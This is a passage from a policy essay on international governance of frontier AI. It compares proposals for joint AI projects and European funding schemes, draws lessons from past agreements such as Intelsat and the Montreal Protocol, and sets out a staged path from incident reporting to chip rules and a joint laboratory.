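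None of the three designs looks possible under President Trump, because he opposes global rules for AI. A later administration would find Belfield's easiest to accept, because the United States would keep the final decision. MAGIC would be the hardest to accept, because the United States would have to stop its own companies' frontier work and hand it to a foreign site.

The companies would have even stronger reasons to resist MAGIC, which offers them no profits. Buying them out could cost the government trillions of dollars, and Belfield expects expropriation to lead to long legal fights. He proposes letting them invest and profit instead. MacAskill proposes that the project hire one or more of them and give them larger training runs than they could afford alone, but the companies left out would have good reason to oppose it.

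Those companies could still train models below 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Above that, they would need approval and would have to show that they were not giving a model the ability to automate much AI research. A company that sells coding tools would find it hard to meet this condition, because AI research consists largely of programming.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative called open global investment, in which people and governments around the world would buy shares in existing AI companies. Companies would find this much easier to accept, and foreigners would share the profits. But buying shares would not stop the companies from racing.

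### What Europe is building

In February 2026 the European Commission launched a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The organisers want a European model with at least 400 billion parameters (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, 2026). That size alone would not put it at the frontier, since DeepSeek-V3 was already larger in 2024. If all 400 billion parameters were active and the developers used about as much text as DeepSeek did, training would take roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, enough that MAGIC's members would have to prohibit it.

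The EU is also inviting companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of expected private investment. If half of the total bought H100s at 2025 prices, the seven sites would have about half a million chips, or roughly 70,000 each. Running at half their top speed, the chips at one site could reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP in about five and a half months. But start-ups, universities and public bodies would share the sites, so a site is unlikely to spend that long on a single model.

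A third scheme, RAISE, is a "virtual institute" for AI in science. It has €107 million of its own and €600 million for computing time on the gigafactories, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes a smaller public project, OpenGPT-X, in which ten German organisations built language models under a grant agreement that gave each its own tasks.

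All of these resemble a shared laboratory operating alongside private ones, and none restricts what companies may build. Europe's main aim is to depend less on foreign technology. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article, criticises the Commission for borrowing CERN's name without creating a comparable research centre. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution devoted to trustworthy AI, which would be closer to what Ho and colleagues had in mind.

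The European schemes could still give allies some bargaining power with Washington. Belfield cites a reported proposal for the EU to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which he thinks could become the core of a joint project without the United States. Public funding for the gigafactories is a tenth of that. For a rival project to be credible, Europe would have to spend far more and persuade the Asian chipmaking countries to join.

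## How could a small group begin and then admit others?

An agreement on frontier AI would probably begin with a few governments, because demanding rules are hard to negotiate among many. The founders would then have to decide whom to admit and on what terms. Reluctant members could vote to weaken the rules, but if the founders keep others out for too long, the outsiders may form their own group.

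### Few members or many

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that the states most willing to cooperate should set the rules first, then admit others as their views move closer to the founders'. This should produce deeper cooperation than admitting every state at the start.

Suppose seven states must share one safety standard on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 9, 8, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and any change needs the votes of two-thirds of the members. If all seven start together and raise the standard one point at a time, they will stop at 3, because going higher takes five votes and only four states want to. If the three states that prefer the highest levels start alone, they will reach 8. When the other four join later, they will all want to weaken the standard, but they will be one vote short of the five they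 need.

Under simple majority voting, the four newcomers could cut the standard to 4, so the founders would be wise to keep at least one of them out until it had changed its mind. A government might do so after watching others apply a rule for a few years and finding it less burdensome than expected. The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founders in the 1950s to 27 members today, and each newcomer had to adopt the existing body of EU law. But a state that wants a standard of 2 would need chips, money or market access in return for accepting 8.

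Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that breadth and depth conflict mainly when every member has to adopt the same policy. If each of the seven states could promise what it was willing to do, their efforts would total 36, compared with 21 under a common standard of 3 and 24 from three founders doing 8 each. Admitting the reluctant states would then not reduce what the keen ones do.

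His reply suits some AI commitments better than others. Countries can pay different amounts into a benefit fund, and every payment helps. But if one member lets its developers run dangerous systems without containment, strict rules elsewhere may not protect anyone. Members' duties could still differ according to what each country had on its territory. A country with no large data centres could promise very little now, as long as it accepted the full rules before building one.

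### How three earlier agreements grew

Three earlier agreements began with a small group: Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his AGI project; the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer; and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports.

| | Founders | Later membership | Entry terms | What drew states in |
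|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Fewer than 20 governments in 1964, mostly American allies | About 80 in 1973 | Membership of the International Telecommunication Union and a share of the costs | Satellite links and a share of the revenue |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries and the European Community in 1987 | 198 parties | Agreed cuts, with ten extra years for many developing countries | Trade with members and, later, money to replace the chemicals |
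| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven countries in 1975 | 48 governments | Consent of every existing participant, based on export laws and nonproliferation record | A say in the rules and standing as a responsible supplier |

The United States could build and launch a satellite network by itself, but it needed other countries to receive the calls. Under Intelsat's interim arrangements of 1964, the American company Comsat held 61 percent of the shares and managed the system. The other founders could accept this because the arrangements were temporary, with talks on permanent ones due in 1969. By then Intelsat had more than sixty members. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 percent of the votes on the governing board and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff.

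The latecomers therefore helped rewrite the founders' rules. Governments joining an AI project might have less influence, because a frontier model doesn't need a foreign partner the way a telephone call does.

The Montreal Protocol used both trade restrictions and funding to encourage countries to join. From 1990, its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, except those that could show they were making the same cuts. China and India stayed out at first, objecting that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

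The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because chemical companies were developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Frontier AI has no substitute, so countries would give up far more by restricting it. The protocol's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided this was impractical. A ban on products made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

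The Nuclear Suppliers Group started after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its seven founders included the United States and the Soviet Union, which shows that rivals can agree on export rules when both fear the spread of a technology. The group has no treaty, which made it easier to include France, a major supplier that had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined the group in 2004.

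The group's admission rule has worked less well. Any participant can refuse an applicant, and China has blocked India, which applied in 2016. The group had already exempted India from its main trade condition in 2008, after heavy American pressure. India therefore got much of the benefit of membership without meeting the entry requirements, while smaller countries had to follow the rules. An AI group that admitted members by unanimous consent could expect similar bargaining.

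### Who could start

The countries that control the chip supply chain could offer the most. They could also build on Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten more members joined in June 2026, including Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. But Pax Silica's declaration is nonbinding, and the group works on supply chains, not on testing or containing AI models.

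OpenAI has called for an American-led group centred on safety. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Just before the UN General Assembly in September, the company called for the United States to lead a coalition on standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). Altman's proposal is close to O'Keefe's bargain of safety rules in return for benefits, though OpenAI would be selling the benefits.

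OpenAI has been less consistent about China. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested connecting the American government's AI testing centre with safety institutes elsewhere to form a body that might include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* instead recommends that the institutes of "democracies and like-minded nations" share evaluations. A group of allies could move faster without China, but it could not ask its own developers to hold back much while Chinese developers carried on.

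The United States and China could begin together instead. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel puts the US share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent. Two governments could cover nine-tenths of that computing power, and they have already agreed to hold a dialogue. Their rules would be hard to evade, but other countries would have to accept them. A bargain between the two might also protect their lead, for example by restricting chip sales even to countries that posed no danger.

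Middle powers, meaning influential countries other than these two, could start without either. On the sidelines of the General Assembly, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding government oversight of frontier models (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Such a group could agree on tests and incident reports, then require them for AI sold in its markets. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, it would also have some influence over chips.

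Such a group risks binding everyone except the countries that matter most. In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty against landmines without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty changed what many armies did, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they feared Russia, which never joined. Middle powers would also struggle to keep restricting their own AI companies if the United States and China were still racing.

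The best starting group depends on the task. Chip rules need the suppliers to take part, and a serious limit on training needs both the United States and China. Middle powers can begin sharing incident reports now, without waiting for those two countries to agree on a training limit.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has started with a broad membership. Of the World AI Cooperation Organization's 29 original signatories, 12 were Asian, 10 were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the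 first to ratify its agreement.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, any state could apply to join the organisation. The agreement sets no criteria for admission, but the council, on which the members sit, would have to approve each application. The organisation would deal only with civilian AI. It would be expected to share technology, help countries build their skills, align technical standards and address risks. These terms would not require a new member to regulate a developer or admit an auditor.

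The council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 could carry a vote. But the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so at first two countries could meet and make decisions. Magliveras worries that this could turn a global organisation into a nearly bilateral one. The first members would also settle the council's procedures and finances before most of the others had a vote.

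Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect an organisation this open to stay shallow, since many members joined for training and technology and might resist expensive safety duties. But China has secured a place where dozens of developing countries already meet, which a small, strict club would lack. A common form for incident reports could spread quickly if the organisation later adopted one.

### Informal group, treaty or patchwork

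An informal arrangement is the quickest to set up. Governments can agree on guidelines and apply them through their own laws, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do. Taiwan makes most of the best chips but cannot join most treaties because few governments recognise it as a state. It can take part in an informal arrangement through a separate statement. An American president can join without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but the next president can leave just as easily.

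A treaty is harder to abandon and can set conditions for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no country had to make cuts while the main users stayed out. Negotiators could set a similar threshold for AI based on shares of computing power. On the UN panel's figures, a two-thirds rule would make American ratification essential, and a 90 percent rule would require China's too. Incident reporting is useful even without the United States and China, so middle powers would have no reason to accept either rule for it.

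*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty supplemented by narrower ones. All states would first agree on objectives, principles and a regular conference, then negotiate protocols on subjects such as access to AI, benefit sharing, military use and public safety. Each state could decide which protocols to sign. The safety protocol would come early and could start with a core group, but should eventually bind every country.

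The safety protocol could have a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and inspections, a joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. These institutions would do little beyond maintaining common standards if AI advanced slowly and became easier to control. If it advanced quickly and control methods lagged, they could move the most dangerous work into the joint laboratory or prohibit it. Governments could therefore create the institutions without first agreeing on how fast AI will progress.

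In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt development, but wanted rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework. Singapore has yet to say who would join its proposed convention or what members would have to do.

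Framework conventions can also stall at the first stage. The 1985 ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol within two and a half years, but the 1992 climate convention did not lead to a protocol with binding targets until 1997, and that protocol did not come into force until 2005. Even two and a half years is slow for AI. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 300-fold in that time.

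The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a framework convention on AI. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were early signatories. The researcher Mina Narayanan told GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI* that the text was "light on details", and Magliveras counted no ratifications by August 2026. Signatories evidently found it easier to sign broad principles than to ratify them. Negotiators of a new convention would do better to open it for signature with at least one finished protocol, probably on incidents.

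In Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predict that no single treaty or organisation will govern AI. They expect a "regime complex", a patchwork of bodies with different members and tasks and no central authority. Climate policy works like this, with separate bodies for science, finance and negotiations. Small groups can handle sensitive subjects while universal bodies handle others, and voluntary norms can bring progress before anyone ratifies a treaty. But bodies can duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one set of rules can go "forum shopping" for another.

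The UN already has a patchwork of AI initiatives, including an ethics recommendation, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). All 193 member states could attend the dialogue's first session in July, but its mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A universal forum is therefore a good place to discuss benefits but probably a poor one to negotiate strict safety rules.

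An informal group could start exchanging reports while governments were still negotiating a framework convention, then turn its working rules into the first protocol. Governments could then draw on some experience from the group when they wrote the binding text.

### A possible sequence

The group could grow in stages, each more demanding than the last, and publish the entry tests for every stage at the start. The time limits and sample sizes here are only illustrations.

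| Step | What members do | Entry test | What a new member gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warn one another of serious AI incidents | A law requiring developers to look for incidents and report them by a deadline; a reply to a practice alert within 24 hours | Warnings from every other member |
| Mutual audits | Examine one another's regulators and developers | A year of reliable reporting; a successful audit by three members | One audit accepted in every member country |
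| Chip rules | Register advanced chips and restrict sales to outsiders | A full register; a random check of 60 chips with none missing | Chips without separate export licences |
| Joint laboratory | Pay for and supervise shared frontier research | Two years of keeping the chip rules; secure facilities; a limit on training elsewhere | A vote, access to the results and a share of any income |

The EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore could begin with incident reports. EU law already requires incident reporting, though the EU might have to add a duty to search for incidents. The United States has no federal reporting duty, so it would need a new rule before it could join. California could use the same form and deadline without being a member. China would have to extend its rules on cybersecurity incidents to cover AI systems that escape a test.

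Mutual audits would give companies a reason to support the arrangement, because a developer could pass one audit instead of five. The auditors would choose which developer to examine, so a government could not present only its most careful company. In a country without frontier developers, the auditors would examine the regulator and the largest data centres. Kenya, for example, could then qualify through its own institutions without first building a frontier model.

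Members might not have to build the chip register from scratch. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department is offering money for a platform to certify and trace shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. The platform is meant to speed up trade within Pax Silica, but similar records could help members track where chips went.

The third step would also require the United States to lift most of its restrictions on selling chips to China if China joined, reported its incidents, passed the audits and registered its chips. If the US government already knows it would refuse, the entry test is a pretence and China has no reason to attempt it. The founders should settle this before they publish the test, even if they decide that China could buy only some kinds of chip.

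A newcomer that took every step in order would need at least three years to reach the laboratory. That may be too slow, so the founders should start registering chips in the first year, while they are still learning to share reports. They could also let a state move faster if it accepted extra inspections. The laboratory might never be necessary, and if members could not agree on who controlled it, they would still have the other arrangements.

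States could stay at whichever step suited them. A government that wanted only warnings could share reports indefinitely. Only states that had accepted the chip rules would vote on changing them. This would keep some of the broad membership that Gilligan thought possible without letting reluctant members weaken the stricter rules, which concerned Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

### Rival blocs

The United States and China are already recruiting for different organisations. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Veronika Blablová calls Serbia's membership of the Shanghai organisation a "wake-up call" for Europe. She also thinks China's bid to lead AI governance is still more an aspiration than an achievement.

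Two rival AI blocs could make each other more dangerous if each loosened its safety rules to stay ahead, or if a warning about an escaped model didn't get from one bloc to the other. Blocs don't always do much harm, though. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, where it would have had very few votes because they were based on international telephone traffic. In 1971 it and eight other socialist countries set up a rival, Intersputnik. Having two satellite networks cost more than having one, without making either less safe.

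The division is not complete, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. Neither group appears to require exclusive membership, and other countries have good reason to keep it that way. Countries in both groups could press each to adopt the same incident form and the same definition of a serious incident. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the Shanghai organisation can give non-members observer status, so a Western-led group could offer the same in return.

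Chip rules would put far more strain on countries with ties to both sides. If one group stopped selling chips to everyone outside it, a country like Kazakhstan might have to choose a side. The rule should therefore restrict sales to countries that fail a published safety test, whatever other organisations they belong to.

### Rules written before the others arrive

Starting with a small group produces deeper cooperation partly because later members have to accept rules they didn't write. That can be unfair, and founders can take advantage of it. China applied to join the world trade system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization only in 2001, on terms stricter in several respects than those the founders had accepted. The Chinese government would probably notice the similarity if it were offered such terms on AI.

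OpenAI's plans would give the United States a considerable head start. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for an American-led global framework. Copying rules that already work would save time, but other governments would then adopt laws that American legislators wrote for American companies after those companies lobbied over them.

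Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a legitimate and globally representative process to make every decision about risks that all of humanity bears, yet they would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first. They can defend this if the danger is urgent and the core group restrains mainly itself. It is much harder to defend once the group denies chips to countries that had no part in writing the test.

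The founders could limit the unfairness by passing the entry tests themselves and letting an independent panel decide whether applicants have passed, so that no member could block a rival as China has blocked India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They could also give developing countries extra time to comply, as the Montreal Protocol does, and adopt its voting rule. Since 1990, tightening existing controls under the Protocol has required majorities of both developed and developing members.

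Intelsat's fixed date for renegotiation may be the most useful precedent, because it gave later members a chance to change the terms the founders had agreed. For AI, five years would be too long to wait if the founders were building a laboratory that could put them permanently ahead. If every member took part in a review after two years, and the laboratory could not expand until the review was finished, latecomers would have a say while they still had something to bargain with.
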